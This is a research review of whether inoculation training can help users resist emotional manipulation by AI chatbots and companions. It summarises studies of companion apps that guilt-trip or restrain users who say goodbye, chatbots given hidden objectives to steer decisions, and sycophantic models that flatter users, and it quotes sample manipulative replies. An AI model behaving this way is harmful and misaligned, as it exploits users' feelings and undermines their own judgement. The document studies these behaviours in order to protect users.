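# Can users be inoculated against emotionally manipulative AI systems?

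## What is psychological inoculation, and what would count as protection?

Psychological inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by exposing them to a weakened version of a persuasive attack, together with the means to answer it, before they meet the full-strength version. The American social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s, when most persuasion researchers studied how to make messages more effective and few studied how to resist them. The name comes from vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it builds defences against the real one. In recent years researchers have used the method mainly against online misinformation.

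Some people now talk every day to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal or romantic relationship with its user. A chatbot can play on a user's guilt, fear, vanity or attachment, and this is emotional manipulation when it bypasses or exploits the user's judgement. Whether training beforehand could also help users resist such manipulation depends partly on what "inoculation" means, since people now use the word loosely, and partly on what counts as protection.

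### Threat and rebuttal

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, began with beliefs that nobody disputes. He reasoned that people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, so a belief shared by everyone around them develops in something like a germ-free environment. They are very sure of it but have had no practice in defending it. Giving them more reasons to believe it does little good, because those reasons seem obvious to them, whereas a mild challenge alerts them to the need to defend it.

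An inoculation message therefore has two parts. The first produces threat, which in this theory means recognizing that one's position is open to attack. The second is a rebuttal prepared in advance, usually two or three counterarguments with an answer to each.

*Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) distinguishes threat from forewarning, which researchers have sometimes treated as the same thing. A forewarning is a statement in the message, such as "people will try to change your mind," while threat is the message's effect on the reader. Forewarning is the most common way to produce threat, but a counterargument can do so alone. For example, someone who has never heard an objection to yearly check-ups learns from the first one that objections exist. The rebuttal then weakens that objection and gives the reader an example of how to argue back.

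According to Compton, a threat must cause enough concern for people to start defending their position, but alarm beyond that threshold seems to add little resistance.

### What McGuire found

McGuire recruited 168 students from an introductory psychology course at the University of Illinois and picked four health beliefs that such students took for granted. One was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year; the others concerned chest X-rays, penicillin and tooth-brushing. He told the students they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, so they would not suspect an attempt to persuade them. They had five minutes to read each passage of about 600 words and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph.

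Some of these passages were supportive defences, which gave two reasons for holding the belief (for example, that yearly check-ups catch illness early and reduce epidemics). Others were refutational defences, which mentioned two objections (for example, that universal check-ups would swamp medical facilities) and refuted both in detail. The students then read the attack, an authoritative-sounding essay that developed two objections at full strength. These were either the objections the student had just seen refuted or new ones. Finally, the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

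| What the students read about the belief | Mean belief afterwards (15 = full agreement) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutational defence, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered scores by 2.50 points. Supportive arguments reduced that drop by 0.60 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Refutations reduced it by 2.22 points, nearly the whole drop, when the attack used the same objections they had refuted. Against new objections, refutations provided almost no protection unless the students had also read supportive arguments.

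Before any attack, though, the supportive defence had looked like the best one. Students who read it and faced no attack rated their beliefs at 13.48, and it was the only defence to raise belief significantly above the level of students who had read nothing. McGuire concluded that the immediate effect of a defence is a poor guide to the resistance it confers. Similarly, how confident users feel at the end of a course on chatbots may be a poor measure of how well it protects them.

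The failure against new objections conflicts with two earlier studies by McGuire and his colleague Papageorgis, which found good protection against them. Those studies left two days or a week between defence and attack. McGuire supposed that people needed this time to think of support for a belief they had never had to defend, which would also explain why giving them supportive arguments immediately compensated for the lack of time. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

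He also thought it risky to generalise from an attack essay that the students had to read to attacks that people expose themselves to voluntarily, or to attacks by peers and friends. Manipulation by an AI companion comes close to fitting both descriptions, because the user chooses to open the app and may well think of the chatbot as a friend.

The basic result has held up reasonably well. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, published by McGuire and Papageorgis in 1961. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, and their final sample was 679 students from three Dutch universities. The beliefs tested were that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters, and the attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no defence, by 2.40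 among those who had read supportive arguments, and by 1.40 among the inoculated. The effect was clearer for education, where inoculated students lost 1.74 points and students with no defence lost 3.04. For antibiotics the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, a gap that could easily be chance. Fransen and colleagues had reused the original antibiotics essays and suspect that the arguments have aged.

The usual reference for the size of the effect across many studies is the 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which covered 54 tests. Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, cite its pooled effect as a Cohen's f of 0.21 for inoculation compared with no treatment and 0.11 compared with supportive messages. Cohen's f measures how far apart the group averages are relative to the usual variation between individuals. With two groups of equal size, doubling f gives the more familiar Cohen's d, the gap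 between the averages in standard deviations. That makes d about 0.42 for the first comparison and 0.22 for the second.

An effect size of 0.42 means that, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen inoculated person would resist better than a randomly chosen untreated person about 62 times in 100. If the treatment did nothing, the figure would be 50. When the comparison is with someone who read a supportive message, it is about 56. The Dutch replication found an effect of the same size compared with no treatment. In that study, inoculation prevented 0.82 points of a 2.22-point loss, or a bit more than a third of the damage. That would be worth having across a large population, but it is far from immunity, and the 2010 figures come from studies that predate today's chatbots.

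Across the tests they pooled, Banas and Rains found that refutations protected people about as well against new objections as against the ones refuted beforehand. This agrees with McGuire's earlier studies but conflicts with the table above.

### The kinds of inoculation, and its neighbours

McGuire's messages were all issue-based, meaning that each defended a particular belief against objections to it. Much of the recent work is technique-based, meaning that it trains people on a method of manipulation, such as emotional language, whatever the topic. This approach is attractive because nobody can write a rebuttal in advance for every false claim on the internet. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short videos of this kind. One of the inoculation videos in a YouTube campaign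 with Google dealt with scapegoating. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (Compton and van der Linden, 2026) describes its weakened dose as a clip from the cartoon South Park in which the characters decide to blame Canada for all of society's ills.

Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique-based inoculation works by the same process as issue-based inoculation. Issue-based treatment gets people to build up arguments for something they already believe, while technique-based training teaches them to spot a trick. A person can know that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. A chatbot's guilt trip or compliment seldom comes with a claim that anyone could refute ahead of time, so training against emotional manipulation will nearly always be technique-based, and the same doubt applies to it.

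Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive forms, people read or watch someone else's refutation. In active forms, they do some of the work themselves, which in McGuire's day meant writing and today more often means playing a game. In *Bad News*, players go through a simulated social media feed, are warned about misinformation, and try out manipulative strategies in weakened and often humorous doses. Active forms don't necessarily work better. Fransen and colleagues note that the reading and writing versions gave the same results in the original 1961 experiment.

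Prebunking is a broader term that covers inoculation and any similar instruction people get before they encounter misleading or manipulative content. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that writers also use "prebunking" for warnings and labels that lack the core elements of inoculation. A label gives people a fact, such as that they are talking to a machine, without explaining what to do with it.

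Forewarning alone tells people only that an attempt to influence them is coming. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) report that Benoit, in an earlier synthesis of 12 studies, concluded that warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones. But they also report that warnings about a message's topic and stance can generate either resistance or susceptibility.

General AI literacy training teaches how AI systems work and where they fail. Compton and van der Linden distinguish inoculation from literacy training by threat: the learner has to feel that their own position is vulnerable. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies this distinction to AI courses. He argues that telling students that chatbots make things up is closer to McGuire's supportive defence than to inoculation, and that students need guided exposure to the failures themselves,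 including a chatbot's habit of agreeing with them. The argument comes from teaching practice, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. Komissarov also concedes that the course deals more with what people do wrong with AI than with how they relate to it emotionally, which is the harder part of the problem.

### An inoculation against a guilty goodbye

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that it is time for bed, and the companion replies that it had looked forward all day to their talk and will now be alone again. What would an inoculation against that message contain?

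The designer must first decide what to protect. McGuire sought to protect a belief. Here, the aim is to protect something closer to an intention, so that users who decide to stop do stop. This stretches the original theory, but not for the first time. Compton and van der Linden list studies that extended inoculation from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and emotional states such as anxiety about public speaking.

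The next part is the forewarning, which might tell users that some companion apps respond to a goodbye in ways that make leaving feel unkind, that this works on sensible people, and that it could work on them too. The last point produces threat and may be the hardest to get right. Compton and van der Linden recount an early study by Compton in which a conventional inoculation failed to protect support for politicians against late-night comedy, and in some cases made things worse. Compton guessed that people were surprised to be warned about something so trivial and reconsidered their support. A chatbot's response to a goodbye could easily strike users as trivial too.

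The third step is the weakened dose. The designer could show a mild manipulative message, such as "Leaving so soon? I was enjoying this", on an ordinary page and from an invented companion with whom the user has no history. Judging the dose is harder than it was with McGuire's essays. The same sentence may be much stronger coming from a companion of six months than from a stranger, so a user's indifference to it in training may be a poor guide to how they would react to their own companion.

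The rebuttal comes next. It names the tactic as a guilt appeal and explains that it works by exploiting the manners people owe one another when they part. It then supplies answers: the chatbot generates text when a message arrives and does not wait in between, nobody owes a program a reason for going to bed, and one goodbye is enough. The rebuttal can also use emotion, and annoyance at the tactic might serve. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, report that emotional rebuttals are less common than reasoned ones but strong when they are used.

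In an active version, the user would also practice by replying to a second, somewhat stronger message and then closing the window. The designer would mix in honest goodbyes, such as a plain "sleep well", and tell users after each message whether they had judged it correctly. Compton and van der Linden argue that such feedback helps people tell whether manipulation is present.

The real test of inoculation is how the user later responds to a full-strength guilt message they have not seen before, at the end of an actual conversation.

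An intervention with only some of these parts is a related technique rather than inoculation. A warning alone is a forewarning, an article on the benefits of a good night's sleep is a supportive defence, and a lesson on how language models produce text is AI literacy. These techniques make good comparison groups, because an experiment that compares inoculation only with no training may show that it works, but can't show which part is responsible.

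### What to measure

Recognition is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers can show people chatbot messages and ask which ones use a manipulative tactic. But someone who answers "manipulative" every time gets full marks on the manipulative ones. A better test also includes honest messages, so that it can separate discernment, the ability to tell manipulative messages from honest ones, from response bias, a general readiness to call any message manipulative. If a test has ten chatbot goodbyes, five of them manipulative, a user who flags all ten has caught all the manipulative ones but shown no discernment. A course that produced only users like that would look very successful on a test without honest messages.

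Researchers usually measure trust by asking users to rate how reliable or well-meaning the chatbot seems. Lower trust counts as protection only if the user had trusted the chatbot too much.

The remaining outcomes measure how the conversation affects people. Belief shift is how much a person's rating of a statement changes from before the conversation to after it, and it suits conversations in which the chatbot argues for something. Compliance means choosing the option the chatbot steered the person towards, such as a particular product. Leaving the conversation is the most concrete outcome, because the experimenter can count the seconds and messages between when the user says goodbye and when they leave.

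There are good reasons to expect that these outcomes often won't improve together. A questionnaire about manipulation prompts people to look for it, so people who spot it there may miss it in a live chat, where nobody asks. A person can recognize a guilt appeal and still feel guilty. Noticing a tactic is also only one of many influences on whether people stay or leave. One user may see through the guilt appeal but stay another ten minutes out of politeness or to tell the chatbot off, while another may notice nothing and leave on time to catch a bus. A person may also distrust a chatbot and still find its argument convincing.

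Research on the effects of misinformation shows a similar pattern. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. They add that few of the studies in one systematic review measured real-world behaviour directly. If a false message can change people's beliefs without much changing their intentions, a treatment that protects their beliefs may also have little effect on their behaviour.

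Which outcome matters most depends on the harm. If an AI system makes users feel guilty for leaving, the most important outcome is probably how long they stay after deciding to go. If it flatters them, the most important outcome is more likely to be a belief or a decision, because flattery may worsen their judgement without making them stay longer.

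## How do conversational AI systems manipulate people emotionally?

Companion apps respond to goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages, and general-purpose chatbots flatter their users. Researchers have counted how often both happen and used short experiments to observe what people do next. The size of the effects in everyday use is much less certain.

### Manipulation, persuasion and support

Influence through feelings counts as manipulation when it bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and most definitions contrast it with rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as giving people facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that they can examine and reject. Manipulation also differs from coercion, which takes options away. When an AI companion pleads with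 a user to stay, for example, the user can still close the app.

A chatbot can appeal to a user's feelings without being manipulative, as when it comforts someone who is grieving or tells a man who plans to drive home drunk to think about whom he might kill. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists making someone feel guilty among common manipulative tactics, but allows that it may not be manipulative when the person plans something seriously immoral. Another tactic on the list suggests a workable test, which is whether the feeling makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. The man's guilt is warranted because he could kill someone. But if a user feels guilty about leaving a chatbot alone for the evening, the guilt makes staying seem more appropriate than it is, because the chatbot isn't lonely.

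Many writers add that manipulation is hidden, and perhaps the hidden part is its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. But guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, and most people would still call them manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, stresses an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. A user can see that a companion is begging them to stay and never consider that the company earns more if they do. Teaching people only to spot the begging would add little in such a case.

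*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of young adults who had dated AI companions, describes a hard case. One woman asked her companion whether she would get to college still single and die alone with her cats. It replied that she was awesome and would meet lots of people, "and you have me." When she later wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her but added that she always had it until then. A kind friend would say most of this, but the companion also offered itself as a substitute. She recalled that the remark made it seem less like a tool and more like a person.

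Chen and Hiniker classify this exchange as fostering co-dependency, which seems harsh based on a few messages. Whether the label fits depends on whether the reassurance helped her to go out or gradually replaced going out, which only a longer record could show. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They hold that attachment to a chatbot can be meaningful and harmless, and call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy.

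### Where it comes from

The simplest source of manipulation is a hidden instruction. A company that runs a chatbot gives it a system prompt, a text that users normally don't see, which can include a goal such as steering people towards a particular product.

Commercial design can lead to manipulation even when nobody orders it. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

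Training is another source of emotional manipulation. Developers optimise models for users' immediate satisfaction, and if users prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree. The result, whether or not anyone intends it, is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong.

It is often impossible to tell from a chat which of these is responsible. The most alarming companion in Chen and Hiniker's interviews threatened to kill itself if the user left. Another user had created it, based on a mentally ill character in a book. The company didn't write the threat, though it chose to host such characters.

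### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies the moment when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two authors judged which were manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent no manipulative replies. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average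 for all six apps is 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In 13%, the companion held the user back, sometimes by acting out a physical struggle. These replies came after four exchanges with a new user, so they did not depend on a long relationship. One of the six apps did not manipulate users who were leaving. This shows that a companion app can work without such manipulation, but it doesn't prove that commercial motives explain the behavior of the other five.

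To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read an exchange like this and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

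| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
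| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14 times, a figure that is large mainly because people who got the neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The curiosity hook kept people about 80 seconds longer, and the needy message 26 seconds longer.

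Ratings after the chat suggested that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people engaged. Guilt explained none of the effect. Anger made people write more but not stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol." An inoculation that uses annoyance at the tactic, as the rebuttal sketched earlier might, could therefore lead users to stop and argue.

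The curiosity hook is the most worrying message in the table because it was by far the most effective, yet it made people no keener to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, even though readers rated it as more manipulative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that perceiving manipulative intent suppresses engagement driven by curiosity. This suggests that recognizing the tactic could protect people, at least against this message. It is not yet evidence that training would work, because people who notice manipulation unprompted may differ from people who need to be taught to notice it.

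The experiment was a poor test of guilt because few people feel that they owe much to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes as after 15, but neither is long enough to form a relationship. Real users can be far more involved. De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with their companions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

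Chen and Hiniker's interviews, from September 2026, show what leaving a companion can be like after weeks or months. They spoke to 16 people from seven countries, nearly all aged 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete the app after her exams, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything." Another said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and wouldn't believe her however much she swore she did. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was left scared to try an AI relationship again. One man came back because of the way his companions waved and moved their mouths when they talked, which a lesson about guilt appeals would not cover.

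These accounts can't show how common such experiences are, because Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, some had already posted publicly about their companions, and participants chose which chats to share. But several participants described feeling responsible for a companion's emotional needs, so it would be premature to conclude from the Jessie experiment that guilt doesn't work.

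### Advice with a hidden objective

Someone saying goodbye at least knows what they want. Someone asking for advice often doesn't, which gives a chatbot more room to steer them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as resolving a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. People rated the options, talked them over with a chatbot and then rated them again.

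Sabour and colleagues compared three chatbots. A neutral one tried to help the user, a manipulative one had a hidden objective of steering the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the manipulative one and 41.5% with the one given tactics. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative chatbots. The paper reports the neutral chatbot's rate as 28.3% in the results and 35.8% in the abstract, but both are well below 60%.

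Few people seemed to notice the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 86% found the manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one. Fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but Sabour and colleagues did not ask about this directly, so more may have been suspicious.

In the emotional scenarios, the chatbot equipped with manipulation tactics tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and used a guilt trip in only 5%. Training people to recognize guilt trips would therefore have prepared them for few of its replies.

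The choices were hypothetical, so bad ones had no real consequences, and people may guard their real decisions more carefully. The experiment also does not show that emotion swayed participants' choices. Plausible but bad advice could have had the same effect, and the set of tactics added little to that effect.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar on a much larger scale, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. They still count a failed attempt as a harm, because it fails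 to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. The result complicates the case for technique-based inoculation, because the tactics may not be what changes people's minds.

### Flattery and the unmade apology

A conversational AI can flatter users without having a hidden objective. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports tests of 11 models on questions about personal and social matters. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, including GPT-4o,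 so the rates today may differ.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with the critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

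The half-point gap may matter more than its size suggests, because it came from one conversation about something that had actually happened to the person. The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more humble.

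People rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and its character as more trustworthy, and they were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. Users have no reason to complain about flattery, as they do about a chatbot that clings when they say goodbye, so companies have little reason to stop it. Cheng and colleagues draw on inoculation research to suggest warning users about flattery.

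### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments ensured that participants were exposed to the manipulation. A field experiment from November 2026 shows how much that can matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

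Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason the covert messages had little effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and conversation starters to give the chatbot more chances to raise it. Even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

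This weak result may not extend to emotional manipulation. The chatbot had secret instructions to make its case for basic income in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. The instructions did not call for guilt, flattery or any appeal to the user's attachment. Chatbots also have far more chances to manipulate emotions than to bring up basic income. People say goodbye in perhaps one conversation in five or ten, and a chatbot can flatter its user in almost any conversation about the user's life. According to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice. Finally, changing someone's opinion on welfare policy is different from influencing their decision to apologise or close an app.

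However, the field experiment casts doubt on how far the laboratory results apply outside the lab. The studies by De Freitas, Sabour and Cheng and their colleagues, like the open conversation about basic income, measured the effect of manipulation once it occurs. In ordinary use, the average effect could be much smaller because many users seldom encounter manipulation, or larger because some encounter it every night. None of these experiments lasted long enough to tell.

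Velez and colleagues also found that participants in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This may discourage companies from pushing opinions on their users, but it would not discourage flattery, which made Cheng's participants more willing to keep using a chatbot.

### How a conversation differs from a misleading headline

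A chatbot writes each message for one person, using what that person has just told it, and if one approach fails, it can try another in the next message. In Sabour's study, the chatbot given manipulation tactics relied more on diversion and invented urgency when the decision was about money, and more on pleasure and guilt when it was about feelings. This variation makes it harder to train people with examples than it is for misleading headlines, which have the same words for everyone. The examples people learn to recognize may look little like the messages they later receive.

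A conversation can also build a relationship, which a website rarely does. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her AI companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. When a user feels this way, doubting the companion's messages can feel like doubting a friend.

The harmful messages may also be infrequent. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. These figures measure users' behavior, not how often the chatbots manipulated them, but they suggest that a problem can be easy to miss among ordinary messages. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single supportive reply may be fine while many similar ones encourage someone to withdraw from other people. Users therefore may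 not be able to judge a chatbot's reply on its own, as they could a headline.

Emotional manipulation also often involves no fact that a user could check. A user can't look up whether they were right to be angry with their sister, the way they could look up whether a vaccine killed thousands of people.

Finally, the user may want the manipulative message. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend, and said this felt good. McGuire's students did not want to hear that yearly check-ups were useless, but someone who opens an app to hear that they were right has much less reason to resist the message.

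## How long does inoculation last?

An AI companion can try to guilt its user into staying every night for months, so a short lesson in resisting guilt trips would have to last for months too. Most of the evidence on how long inoculation lasts comes from research on misinformation. It suggests that a single dose loses much of its effect within a month, but estimates of how long the effect lasts range from two days to at least five months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measured the effect.

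### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The researchers tested inoculation by text, game and video, and measured the effects immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days. Some people received a booster around day 10.

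The text experiment, with 1,825 people, was the closest to McGuire's method because its message defended one belief. Participants either read an inoculation message about climate change or did a word-sorting task. Immediately or after a delay, they read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. They then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who think humans are causing it (the correct answer is 97%). Without inoculation, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. When people read the inoculation message just before the petition, the average rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

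The game experiment, with 674 people, used *Bad News*, which teaches six misinformation techniques. Participants rated how reliable various social media posts seemed.

The three video experiments are the most relevant to chatbots because the video taught people to notice emotionally manipulative language. Participants rated ten news posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or neutral version. Their discernment score was the difference between their ratings of the two kinds.

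| Treatment | Effect immediately (standard deviations) | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and by much less over the next three weeks. Part of the lasting effect may be memory for a fact, since the text also included the scientific consensus, which people were then tested on.

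Maertens and colleagues wanted 220 people in each group but ended up with about 135, too few to rule out that the game still had a small effect.

In the text and game experiments, nearly half of the people due for a test at 30 days dropped out, and in the final video experiment, 60% dropped out between the first and last sessions. Dropout was similar across groups, so it probably did not distort the comparison between trained and untrained people much. But people who finish a month-long study are probably more conscientious than the average app user, and they may remember a lesson for longer.

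Maertens and colleagues suspect that the effects of the texts in the table lasted longer than those of the game because the texts taught a more specific lesson, and one claim about climate scientists is easier to remember and recognize than six techniques. They cite a study in which the effects of texts faded faster than those of a game when both taught techniques. Training against guilt trips would also teach a technique, so the game and video are probably better guides than the texts to how long its effects would last.

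Even the video results are inconsistent. In the final experiment, the effect was still clear after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that, without a booster, the effects of videos lost statistical significance within two weeks. A likely reason is that everyone in the final experiment took the discernment test immediately after the video, whereas an earlier experiment used separate groups for the immediate and later tests.

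### Why a test can act as a booster

Earlier experiments on *Bad News* had already provided evidence that testing matters. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) had people play either *Bad News* or Tetris and rate the reliability of news headlines. In one experiment, 118 people completed several rounds of ratings over three months. Among *Bad News* players, the average rating of fake headlines fell from 3.29 before the game to 2.68 immediately after it and 2.49 at the end of the three months. In the Tetris group, it fell from 3.47 to 3.39 and then 3.20.

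Another experiment tested participants immediately after the game and not again until two months later. Ratings fell from 3.14 to 2.64 after the game but had risen to 2.90 by the follow-up, when the effect was no longer significant. Ratings of headlines that used emotional language followed a similar pattern, falling from 3.34 to 2.76 and then rising to 3.14.

The effect in the first experiment probably lasted because the tests gave people practice. To judge whether a headline is manipulative, people have to recall the lesson and apply it, which strengthens their memory of it. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports a further experiment that found that memorized answers did not explain the lasting effect. An experiment with an immediate test therefore measures the combined effect of the lesson and the practice, while people who see a video in an advertisement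 usually get only the lesson.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the effect of inoculation from the effect of being tested immediately afterwards. In an experiment with 503 people, some participants rated posts right after watching an inoculation video and again 48 hours later, while others rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, the first group was 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. For the second group, the difference was 0.01. Another experiment, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, gave very similar results, along with evidence that the immediate test worked by strengthening memory of the lesson.

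Someone who watches a video about guilt trips on Monday might therefore have no protection left by Wednesday. But 48 hours is unlikely to be a general limit. The climate text still had half its effect after eight days, and its readers took no immediate test.

In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) tested each person only once, on a random day in the month after training. For training, participants played *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about manipulation in vaccine misinformation, including emotional storytelling. The average effect was 0.76 standard deviations over the first ten days. After that it was about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

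This looks much better than what Capewell and colleagues found, but *Bad Vaxx* had a built-in test: it ended with a short exercise in spotting misleading headlines, with feedback on each answer. The estimates are also very imprecise. The project recruited 8,525 people, but the reported statistics imply that the analysis of the first ten days included fewer than 50. The plausible range for the effect over those days ran from 0.04 to 1.47.

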